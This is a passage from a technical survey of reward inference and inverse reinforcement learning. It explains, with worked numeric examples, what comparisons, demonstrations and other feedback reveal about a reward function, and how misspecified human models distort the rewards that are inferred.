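| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None, for steps that can happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
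| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplying R by a positive number, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the single-step rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and multiplying R by a positive number |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over whole trajectories | Exactly the two changes in the row above |

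None of the comparisons can reveal the reward for a step that cannot happen in the environment. Comparisons of whole trajectories also cannot reveal the reward for a step that the person could never reach from a starting state. Skalse and colleagues identified some, but not all, of the changes to the reward function that would leave noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories unchanged.

The first row has an exact form. A new reward R′ leaves the same actions optimal if there are numbers Ψ(s) such that

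E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new reward, so the condition states that an optimal action achieves this value and any other action falls short of it.

This result assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the optimal actions. An expert whose reward was zero everywhere would therefore sometimes take every action, so the assumption excludes the zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell. It also means that the person who always goes to the window shows that the window is strictly better than the desk. If experts might ignore some optimal actions, the zero reward fits their behaviour again.

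An observer also normally sees only the trips an expert takes, and an optimal expert doesn't visit every state. The rewards in the unvisited states can take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there. Boltzmann-rational people eventually try every action, so unlimited data from them covers every reachable state.

### Why noise reveals strength of preference

According to the table, noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones. The rug example shows why. The long route's return is 2w − 2 higher than the short route's, where w is the penalty for each rug step.

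| Rug penalty w | Advantage of the long route | Probability of the long route, β = 1 | Probability of the long route, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.9997 | 1 |

Without noise, the person takes the long route every time whether w is 2, 3 or 5, so the observer learns only that w is above 1. With noise, the error rate reveals the size of the difference, as it did for the noisy expert at the window. If P is the probability of the long route, then

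2w − 2 = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

A probability of 0.88 therefore gives w = 2. At w = 5, the person takes the short route only about once in 3,000 trips, so measuring a large penalty requires far more data.

This works only because the observer knows how the mistakes depend on the returns. If the person instead pressed the wrong button one time in ten, the observer would see the long route chosen 90 per cent of the time for any w above 1, and would again learn only which route has the higher return. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise also fail to reveal the strength of a preference.

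The order alone may not be enough for a robot that has to take risks. Suppose a robot can carry a tray by a slow, safe route or by a fast one on which it spills the tray half the time. A fast delivery is worth 3, a slow one 1 and a spill 0. The fast route then averages 1.5 and is the better choice. If a fast delivery were worth 1.5, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the fast route would average 0.75 and the robot should take the slow one. A perfectly reliable person who compares the three outcomes gives the same answers in both cases. A noisy person with β = 1 would choose a fast delivery over a slow one 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second.

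When a person's answers contain no noise, there are two ways to learn how strong their preferences are. One is to ask about gambles. With w = 2, the long route returns 4, the short route returns 2 and staying put returns 0, so the person should be indifferent between the short route for certain and an even chance of the long route or staying put. The other is to compare fragments of different lengths. If the person finds one step on the rug exactly as bad as three ordinary steps, and an ordinary step has a reward of −1, then the rug penalty is 2. This works only if the rewards of several steps can add up to match another reward. They can't in the tray example, where each task ends after one choice, so the table's answers for noiseless fragments depend on the environment.

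### Fragments and whole trajectories

Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less than comparisons of fragments because they show only total rewards. In the example with A and B, comparing the two whole routes cannot separate the original rewards from the shaped ones, but comparing the single move from A to B with the direct move to the goal can. Under the original rewards, −1 and 6, the person would prefer the direct move with probability above 0.999. Under the shaped rewards, 4 and 2, the person would prefer the move to B with probability 0.88.

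To prove that noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward, Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with a fragment that contains no steps at all. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the reward for the step is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that the person prefers the step to nothing. If the step costs 1, P is 0.27. The proof is correct, but the question is an odd one to put to a person, and the methods in use show people two clips of equal length. Those comparisons leave a constant per step undetermined, which can make a robot pace back and forth. The result is therefore an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal, and real sets of comparisons will usually fall short of it.

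This extra ambiguity often does no harm in the same environment, where Skalse and colleagues find that every source in the table except noiseless comparisons is enough to compute an optimal policy. Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked by how much they reveal. For example, the expected return of taking each action and then following a known policy rules out potential shaping, but reveals only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. The return of each whole trajectory distinguishes those outcomes but allows some potential shaping. An observer who has both sources therefore knows more than an observer with either one. However, most sources seem to share similar gaps within a single environment, and Skalse and colleagues expect more benefit from using several environments.

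### Moving to different dynamics

Demonstrations are much less reliable when a robot has to use the inferred reward in a different environment, because they reveal at most the average reward of an action, E[R(s, a, s′)], which depends on how likely each outcome is.

Suppose people cross a wet floor and slip half the time. The true reward is 4 for arriving and −2 for slipping, so crossing is worth 1 on average. The robot will work on a drier floor, where it slips 10 per cent of the time. The table shows three rewards that predict the same demonstrations on the wet floor.

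| Reward for arriving | Reward for slipping | Average on the wet floor | Average on the drier floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| −10 | 12 | 1 | −7.8 |
| 124.75 | −122.75 | 1 | 100 |

The last column could contain any number. The observer has one equation for two unknown rewards, so some pair of rewards will always give the average on the wet floor and any chosen average on the drier one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. If they differ everywhere, the demonstrations put no limit on the average reward of any action in the new environment, even though the reward fits the old one perfectly. The result also covers any other evidence an observer could calculate from the expected returns of actions.

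The problem can arise even when the first environment has no chance outcomes. If nobody ever slips on the first floor, behaviour there does not constrain the reward for slipping. The same can happen with potential shaping. Suppose that a locked door in the new environment traps anyone who goes to B, where they earn 0 for each further step. Under the original rewards, going to B returns −1 and going direct returns 6. A program using the shaped rewards, and assuming 0 for the new step of waiting at B, would calculate a return of 4 through B and 2 for the direct move, so it would go to B and be trapped. The correct shaped reward for waiting at B is −1 per step, but the observer could not have known this because nobody waited there in the first environment.

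Comparisons can do better here because the person sees what actually happened. Someone who compares clips of an arrival and a slip reveals that the arrival is better by 6, and this holds however often the robot slips. But the slip has to be possible in the environment where the person makes the comparisons.

### Narrower classes of reward

The wet-floor examples rely on rewards that can depend on the next state. Many researchers use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, R(s, a). With rewards of this form, the three rewards in the last table become a single reward of 1 for crossing, so the ambiguity between them disappears.

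The robot may still get the wrong answer. Suppose it can also walk around the wet patch for a reward of 2. On the wet floor, walking around is better. On the drier floor, crossing is really worth 3.4, but the simpler reward still values it at 1, so the robot keeps walking around. Skalse and colleagues point out that the restriction amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care which outcome occurs. A designer could instead add a state for having slipped, with its own reward, but the observer would then need data about that state.

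Potential shaping also remains possible under this restriction, though in fewer forms. If outcomes are certain, however, the state and action together determine the next state, so a reward on states and actions allows every form. A constant potential remains possible in any endless task with discounting, and it adds the same amount to the reward at every step.

Rewards that depend only on the current state, like those for the desk and the window, are easier to identify. Kang's general condition is that an observer can recover such a reward, up to a constant, if only constant potentials change the rewards in a way that depends only on the current state. The condition fails when people cannot influence what happens next. For example, a person's actions do not affect the weather, so an observer cannot learn from demonstrations whether the person likes rain.

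*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to learn a reward on states that will work in other environments. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the program's. Its score for each step is the sum of a reward and a change in potential:

score = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

h is meant to absorb everything specific to the old environment, so that g will transfer. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Demonstrations already contain that information. Separating it correctly into g and h requires four further conditions, and the ambiguity returns if any of them fails: the true reward depends only on the state, outcomes are certain, the possible moves connect the states in a suitable way, and training reaches its exact solution.

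### Which evidence to collect, and where

Limits that apply to unlimited data may be a poor guide to someone who can ask only five questions. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared the two situations. They study *machine teaching*, in which a teacher who knows the true reward chooses the examples that will convey it best. Their teacher never makes mistakes, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Every piece of feedback therefore becomes one or more inequalities:

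w · (Φ(better trajectory) − Φ(worse trajectory)) ≥ 0

Here w lists the weights and Φ gives the discounted feature totals. With two features, the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a wedge of a disc, and a thinner wedge means less ambiguity.

After five random queries in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and halts. If five actions are available at each of ten steps, one demonstration provides 40 inequalities, four per step, though many may be redundant, while one comparison provides only one.

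With unlimited data, comparisons left the smallest range of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and halts. If a person can take a clean detour, cross a rug or cross wet paint, and always takes the detour, no number of demonstrations in that room will show whether crossing the rug is worse than crossing the paint. A comparison of those two routes would show this, and a robot needs to know it if it later works in a room without a detour.

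Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons are better than each of the other three types when the environment contains at least one such extra ranking. Demonstrations rank only the best trajectories against others from the same starting state. Corrections can rank two inferior trajectories, but only if both begin in the same state. A halt ranks a trajectory against a version of itself that stops early, so it involves only the features that the robot met.

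The proof treats each choice as leading to one trajectory. The results of Skalse and colleagues suggest caution in extending it to cases where outcomes depend on chance. In the tray example, an optimal demonstration reveals whether the risk is worth taking, but noiseless comparisons of the possible outcomes do not.

The change in ranking also takes more data than one might expect. Larian and colleagues repeated the test with between 1 and 20 queries, drawing 100 random sets of each size. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 or more queries but did not overtake them. Corrections and halts improved slowly and then levelled off, because new queries mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown.

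Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of every type can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. If every route in a room crosses exactly one doormat, no choice between routes depends on how much the person dislikes doormats, so the weight on doormats can take any value without violating an inequality. In a second room with a route that avoids the mat, some of those values would lead the robot to choose the wrong route. The general proof similarly finds a direction in which the trajectories in the first environment never differ, and changes the weights along it until they contradict a preference in the second. In 200 randomly generated grids of six squares, the width of the wedge varied greatly with the layout, even though each wedge was based on all the optimal demonstrations available.

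Their teaching method therefore chooses environments first. It repeatedly adds the environment that offers the most inequalities not yet covered, then chooses feedback within those environments in the same way. Larian and colleagues used 50 grid worlds and 50 layouts with lava, holding out 10 of each for testing. They compared the method with a teacher that drew the same number of queries at random from all the training environments. They measured *regret*, the return that a robot lost in the test environments by following the inferred reward instead of the true one.

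The chosen lessons led to zero regret for all four types of feedback in the grid worlds, and to close to zero regret in the lava layouts. Random lessons led to higher regret for every type in both settings. The table shows how many environments each teacher used on average.

| Feedback | Grid worlds, chosen | Grid worlds, random | Lava, chosen | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
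| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Halts | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The random teacher did worse despite using more environments, so the difference depended on whether the environments revealed something new about the reward, not just on their variety. Halts needed the most lava layouts and were the least reliable. With chosen lessons, the average regret across all 50 layouts was 0.188 for halts and zero for the other three types. With random lessons, however, halts did better than comparisons in the lava layouts. The teacher tended to halt the robot just before it entered lava, the most important feature, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

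These results show what well-chosen evidence can achieve, but a robot trying to infer an unknown reward could not choose evidence this way, because the method uses the true reward to select it. The test environments also came from the same generator as the training environments. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### Choosing the simplest reward that fits

If no more environments are available, an observer can still choose among the rewards that fit by assuming that the true one is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to people whose goals change during a task. For example, someone may explore, become thirsty and look for water, and then go home. Changing goals make the ambiguity worse, because the observer can choose a new set of values v(s) at every time step.

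Shehab and colleagues' first method searches for the reward that changes the fewest times. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes, because extending a period as far back as possible never makes the earlier ones harder to explain.

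They tested it on a five-by-five grid with tasks of 50 steps, in which the simulated person's reward changed five times. The results are averages over ten random sets of rewards. In the last column, 1 means the inferred periods match the true ones exactly, and 0 is the average score for random guessing.

| Data | Changes found | Agreement with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
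| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 trajectories | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With less data, the method finds too few changes, because a simpler history still fits the uncertain estimates of behaviour. The table also shows that exact recovery took millions of trajectories even on a grid of 25 squares, far more than a person could supply.

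The second method looks for the fewest features that can explain all the rewards over time. Finding this minimum exactly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the *nuclear norm*, a related quantity that computers can handle efficiently. In their test, the true reward combined two features, being at home and being at the water, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered both.

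They then applied the inferred reward in two new grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares that are hard to leave. They compared it with a 2022 method by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, which assumes that the weights change gradually, and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers one fixed reward. The scores measure how well each policy predicts optimal behaviour in the new grid, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

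| Policy in the new grid | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Fixed reward, maximum entropy | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Gradually drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The reward with the fewest features came close to the best possible score in both grids. The fixed reward did worse than copying the old policy in both, and the drifting weights did worse in the grid with barriers. When the environment changes, inferring a reward can therefore work better or worse than imitation, depending on which of the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour the observer picks.

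In both experiments, the true rewards had the simple structure the method was looking for, so the tests show that the methods can find such a structure, but not that people's rewards have it. Looking for other kinds of simplicity can lead to the wrong reward. In the example with A and B, an observer who prefers as many zeros as possible will find three rewards with only one nonzero number: 2 for moving from A to B, 2.22 for moving from B to the goal, or −2 for going direct. All three fit the patient person's behaviour perfectly. Under these rewards, the impatient person would go through B on between 75 and 88 per cent of trips, but that person does so on only 12 per cent.

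## What happens when the assumed human is wrong, 2020 to 2026

The results on unlimited evidence assume that the model of the human is exactly right, which no model of a real person is. When the model is wrong, more data can make the observer more certain of the wrong reward function.

### Options the person never had

If a chair blocks the short route, a person taking the long one gives no evidence about the rug penalty w, as with the box in the first section. But a robot that doesn't know about the chair still raises its belief in w = 2 from 0.50 to 0.88 after one trip, and to above 0.9999 after five.

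Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied errors in a robot's assumptions about what the person could have chosen. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

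They sorted the errors by how the robot's assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was actually available to the person. The table shows their simulation results. Regret here is the return a robot loses compared with one that knows the real choice set, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Robot's error | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
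|---|---|---|---|
| Omits real options | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Adds imaginary options | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Adds imaginary options | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

Each row covers 24 random pairs of choice sets, six in each of four 20-by-20 grids with lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their set. Median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. But the worst case in the last row had a regret of 24.7.

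In the chair example, the same mistake can make the robot's estimate of the penalty better or worse. If the true penalty is 2, the long route was the best one anyway, so the mistake moves the estimate closer to the true value. It moves the estimate further away if the true penalty is 0, because the best route was then the blocked one.

Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects of omitting and adding options cancel out on average when the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the set the robot assumes. Swapping the two sets turns a case where the robot omits real options into one where it adds imaginary options. The person's choice stays the same, and the robot's regret has the same size but the opposite sign. The expected regret is therefore zero if the two cases are equally likely, but not necessarily if the designer always errs in the same direction.

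A robot can infer the opposite of a person's preference when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes was available. Suppose every route across a room takes six steps, and furniture leaves the person only two routes, one with three steps on the rug and one with four. The person dislikes the rug and takes the route with three. The table shows what a robot concludes at β = 1 if it starts with equal belief in three candidates: w = 2 (dislikes the rug), w = 0 (doesn't mind it) and w = −2 (likes it).

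| Rug steps on the routes the robot thinks were open | Belief in w = 2 | Belief in w = 0 | Belief in w = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (correct) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0, 3 and 4 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

A robot that wrongly assumes a clear route was available, and leaves out the worst route, infers that the person likes walking on rugs. If it also includes the worst route, it infers that the person is indifferent to rugs, which is still wrong but less harmful. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of a large assumed choice set. However, a larger set is more likely to include routes that were never open, as the chair example shows.

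In Freedman and colleagues' most realistic test, the simulated person was biased by the word "goal" and considered only demonstrations that ended there. The robot assumed the person had also considered one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. When the person gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava, the robot treated this as a free choice, inferred a badly wrong reward and had a regret of 0.666. A robot can detect this kind of error only when the person does something it assumed was impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe policy when that happens. They tested only demonstrations, and no real people took part.

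### Biases that help and biases that mislead

An observer who knows the options may still be wrong about how the person chooses between them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a range of biases by changing one part at a time of the *Bellman update*, the standard formula for working out how good a state is:

V(s) = max over actions a of E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

| Part of the formula | Biases that result from changing it |
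|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann-rational choice |
| Outcome probabilities | Optimism, pessimism, or a wrong idea of how much one controls chance events |
| Reward | Weighing losses and gains differently |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |

They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check an inference against it. In 20 random decision problems, each with 64 candidate rewards, an observer who knew the person's bias computed the exact probability of each candidate. After 30 steps of behaviour, the observer had learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except the one about gains and losses. Moderately strong optimism was the most informative.

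Rational people with different rewards often behave identically, as in the earlier example of the hole. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into the next lane, and four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer typically assigned the true reward a probability of 50 per cent with three-step drivers, 44 per cent with five-step drivers and 25 per cent with seven-step drivers, which is no better than guessing among the four.

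The comparison is tilted in favour of irrationality because it uses the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice instead of the true bias reduced the observer's accuracy by far more than any difference between the biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

Suppose a short-sighted person can have a snack worth 2 nearby or a meal worth 5 further away. The meal is too far ahead to enter the person's plans, so the person takes the snack. An observer thinks the meal is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5, and assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing the snack is 0.73 if the meal is worth 1 and 0.05 if it is worth 5. The observer's belief in the true value therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.06, which is worse than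 if the observer had ignored the choice. As in the chair example, the observer assumes the person rejected an option that the person never considered.

A rough model of the bias is often enough to avoid most of this damage. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring it. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the observer cannot learn the bias from behaviour alone, so it needs some other source of information. Comparisons carry a similar risk if people judge clips by regret and the observer assumes that people judge them by total reward.

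### Estimating β for each type of evidence

Most methods use a single constant for β, even though it is easier to say which of two robot movements looks better than to steer a robot arm through a good one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for estimating β from data separately for each type of feedback, based on simulations and a study with real people. Overestimating people's reliability could make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting β helped even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann rule does not describe, presumably because a low β makes the observer treat biased behaviour as weak evidence.

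Choices alone determine only the product of β and the difference in returns, so estimating β requires some choices with known rewards, such as those in a game with fixed prizes. If one of two options is worth 2 more than the other, players who pick it 88 per cent of the time have a β of 1, and players who pick it 60 per cent of the time have a β of 0.2.

The estimates matter most when two pieces of evidence conflict. Suppose someone prefers the long route when asked to compare the two, but steers the robot along the short one. An observer that assumes the same β for both acts will still give w = 2 its initial probability of 0.50. If β is actually 2 for comparisons and 0.2 for steering, that probability should be 0.97. β also affects which type of evidence is worth collecting. When people act very suboptimally, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations, even if β is the same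 for both.

With unlimited demonstrations, a wrong β does much less harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer with the right Boltzmann model but the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. For example, assuming a β twice as large as the true one halves every inferred reward, which doesn't change any decision.

That protection requires the observer to infer every reward. In the rug example, the observer already knows that a step costs 1, so assuming the wrong β changes the inferred rug penalty but not the step cost. If the true values are w = 2 and β = 1, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers w = 1.5. In a larger room where the short route has four steps on the rug and the detour adds seven steps, the detour is better by 1 under the true penalty but worse by 1 under the inferred penalty.

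### How accurate the human model has to be

Every human model is somewhat wrong, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They measure the error in the human model by the *KL divergence*, the average difference between the logarithms of the real and predicted action probabilities, which is zero when the two policies are identical. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

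Their pessimistic result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any dataset and any assumed model of the human, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and for whom every observed action was the most likely one. Even so, the reward inferred using the assumed model has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The unknown parameter is close to 0, so the person should prefer low numbers, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so short that the person's behaviour hardly differs from the observer's model overall. If the dataset contains only the number 1, the observer infers a parameter close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall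 exactly on the observed actions.

Their optimistic result is an upper bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound requires that only the true reward fits the data best under the person's real policy, which sets aside all the ambiguity that partial identifiability creates. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, meaning that as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c.

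With unlimited data, the true reward fits the data worse under the assumed model than the best possible fit by exactly D. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from the observer's estimate fits worse than the estimate by at least (c/2)d². So for the true reward, (c/2)d² can't be larger than D.

The rug example with β = 1 satisfies the curvature condition, but c depends heavily on how large the penalty might be. The last column of the table gives the largest error in w that the bound allows when D is 0.01. The divergence has this value if, for instance, the person takes the long route on 88 per cent of trips and the model predicts 83 per cent.

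| Possible values of w | c | 2/c | Largest error in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.42 | 4.8 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.071 | 28 | 0.53 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.0013 | 1,500 | 3.9 |

When w is large, the person almost always takes the long route, so increasing w further hardly changes the behaviour and the curve is nearly flat. The bound still holds but is too loose to be much use. In other tasks the condition fails. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the probability of going up has two peaks.

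They also bound D for two biases. If the person's discount rate is γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, then D is at most 2|A|R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)), where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9. The divergence between a coin toss and the person who takes the long route 88 per cent of the time is only 0.33. The bound for wrong beliefs about how the world works has a similar form.

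The experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. In small grids, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with D when simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when the simulated player misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training.

Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad, using a human model that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation. Its estimate became steadily more accurate as the imitation's share increased. This is evidence that better models help with a real human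 bias. But the observer had only one number to infer, and improvements to a human model in practice may not be as gradual as mixing in more of the true policy.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about demonstrations. Their 2022 results show which errors each common human model is robust to when the observer has unlimited data. The third model in the table is the version of maximum entropy that handles chance outcomes correctly.

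| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

According to the entry for Boltzmann models and best policies, an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann choice can still find the best action if the person chooses it most often. For example, if a person presses the wrong button one time in ten, the observer will misjudge the strength of the preference but still find the right action. This guarantee does not cover the smoker who wants to quit, whose most frequent action is not the best one.

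None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about how actions lead to outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the resulting errors can be. Its measure compares the inferred reward with the true one by removing potential shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, scaling both rewards to the same size and taking half the distance between them. A result of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they are exact opposites. If the assumed discount rate or outcome probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

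The earlier example with A and B shows how a tiny error can matter so much. The person discounts at 0.9 and prefers the route through B by 2, but the observer assumes 0.91. The table shows two rewards that fit the person's behaviour perfectly under that assumption.

| Rewards (A to B, B to goal, A to goal) | Advantage of B at γ = 0.91 | Advantage of B at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 9.89, 6 | 2 | 1.9 |
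| −902, 1,000, 6 | 2 | −8 |

An observer who infers the first reward is almost right. If the observer infers the second, a prize of 1,000 multiplies the 0.01 error in the discount rate enough to reverse the preference. Few people would find the second reward plausible, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out.

This explains much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best and that rewards have a fixed maximum size. These assumptions exclude most examples of this kind. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible true reward and every reward that might fit. They point out that the best-fitting reward is not unique in most real cases, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity usually holds.

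The two lines of work also differ on what counts as a small error. Suppose the two routes across the room are the only options. With β = 1, the person takes the long route on 50.5 per cent of trips if w is 1.01 and on 49.5 per cent if w is 0.99. These rewards are nearly identical by Hong and colleagues' measure but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because they rank the routes in opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this problem, so a small error in predicted behaviour can always reverse the ranking. In the example, taking the wrong route lowers the reward by only 0.02. But measuring the distance between parameters can also miss a serious mistake, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary and a preference that looks tiny in one unit may be the only one that matters in a given task.

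For a task with a few unknown weights of limited size, Hong and colleagues' results are the better guide, and work on more accurate human models should be worthwhile. This fits the finding that a rough model of a bias is often good enough, since Chan and colleagues' observer chose among 64 rewards of moderate size. An observer trying to infer a person's preferences in general has no such limits to rely on and loses the guarantees. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is still among them. In their extreme example, only a single kind of step has any reward, and the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best.

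### People who are still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed policy. They study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards it receives, and who updates an estimate after every step.

Their first model is the no-regret learner, whose average loss shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single state, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. If the learner has lost 100 over 10,000 steps, the observer has lost at most 101, or about 0.01 per step. With several states, the observer remembers the latest action in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

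But the observer may learn nothing else. Suppose a newcomer to a city tries one café on the first day and goes back every day. This person has no regret whether the other cafés are terrible or just as good. The observer's guess about the other cafés may therefore be wrong, and watching more visits won't improve it. If the café closes, the observer can't tell where the person would like to go next.

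The second model gives the observer more information. The learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on an estimate of the rewards, and that estimate converges to the truth. It still occasionally takes inferior actions, and the observer can infer how inferior they are from how often it takes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer computes the frequency of each action so far, takes the logarithm and divides by β, which gives the rewards up to a constant.

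Early, uninformed choices distort these frequencies, but their influence fades. Suppose one café is better than another by 2 and β = 1. The learner chooses evenly between them for 100 visits and then goes to the better one 88 per cent of the time. The observer's estimate of the difference is 0.80 after 200 visits, 1.68 after 1,000 and 1.96 after 10,000. An observer who discarded the first 100 visits would reach an accurate estimate sooner, but would have to know when the learning had ended.

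Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the observer's total error. One part of the bound comes from the randomness of the learner's choices, and another from the learner's own mistakes about the rewards. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of steps, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so its average error per step shrinks towards zero. The bound is weaker when the learner takes some actions very rarely. With several states, the observer recovers each action's expected return instead of its immediate reward, and errors in rarely visited states count for less.

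Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these guarantees but do not test them on people. They assume that the observer knows β and that the learner's estimates eventually become perfect. The second assumption excludes people who never fully understand a task, and the researchers leave models of such people to future work. They conjecture that an observer of a Boltzmann-rational learner can also match the learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows like the square root of the number of steps. They leave open whether their bounds are as tight as possible, what happens when the rewards are random, and how much more an observer could learn by influencing the learner's actions instead of only watching.

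## Response times, facial reactions, edits and follow-up messages, 2020 to 2026

An observer who sees only a person's choices has to assume how reliably that person chooses. People also provide evidence when they hesitate, frown, rewrite a draft, complain or press a thumbs-up button while using a system. Like corrections and shutdowns, these reactions take little effort to give but are hard to interpret.

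### How response times reveal strength of preference

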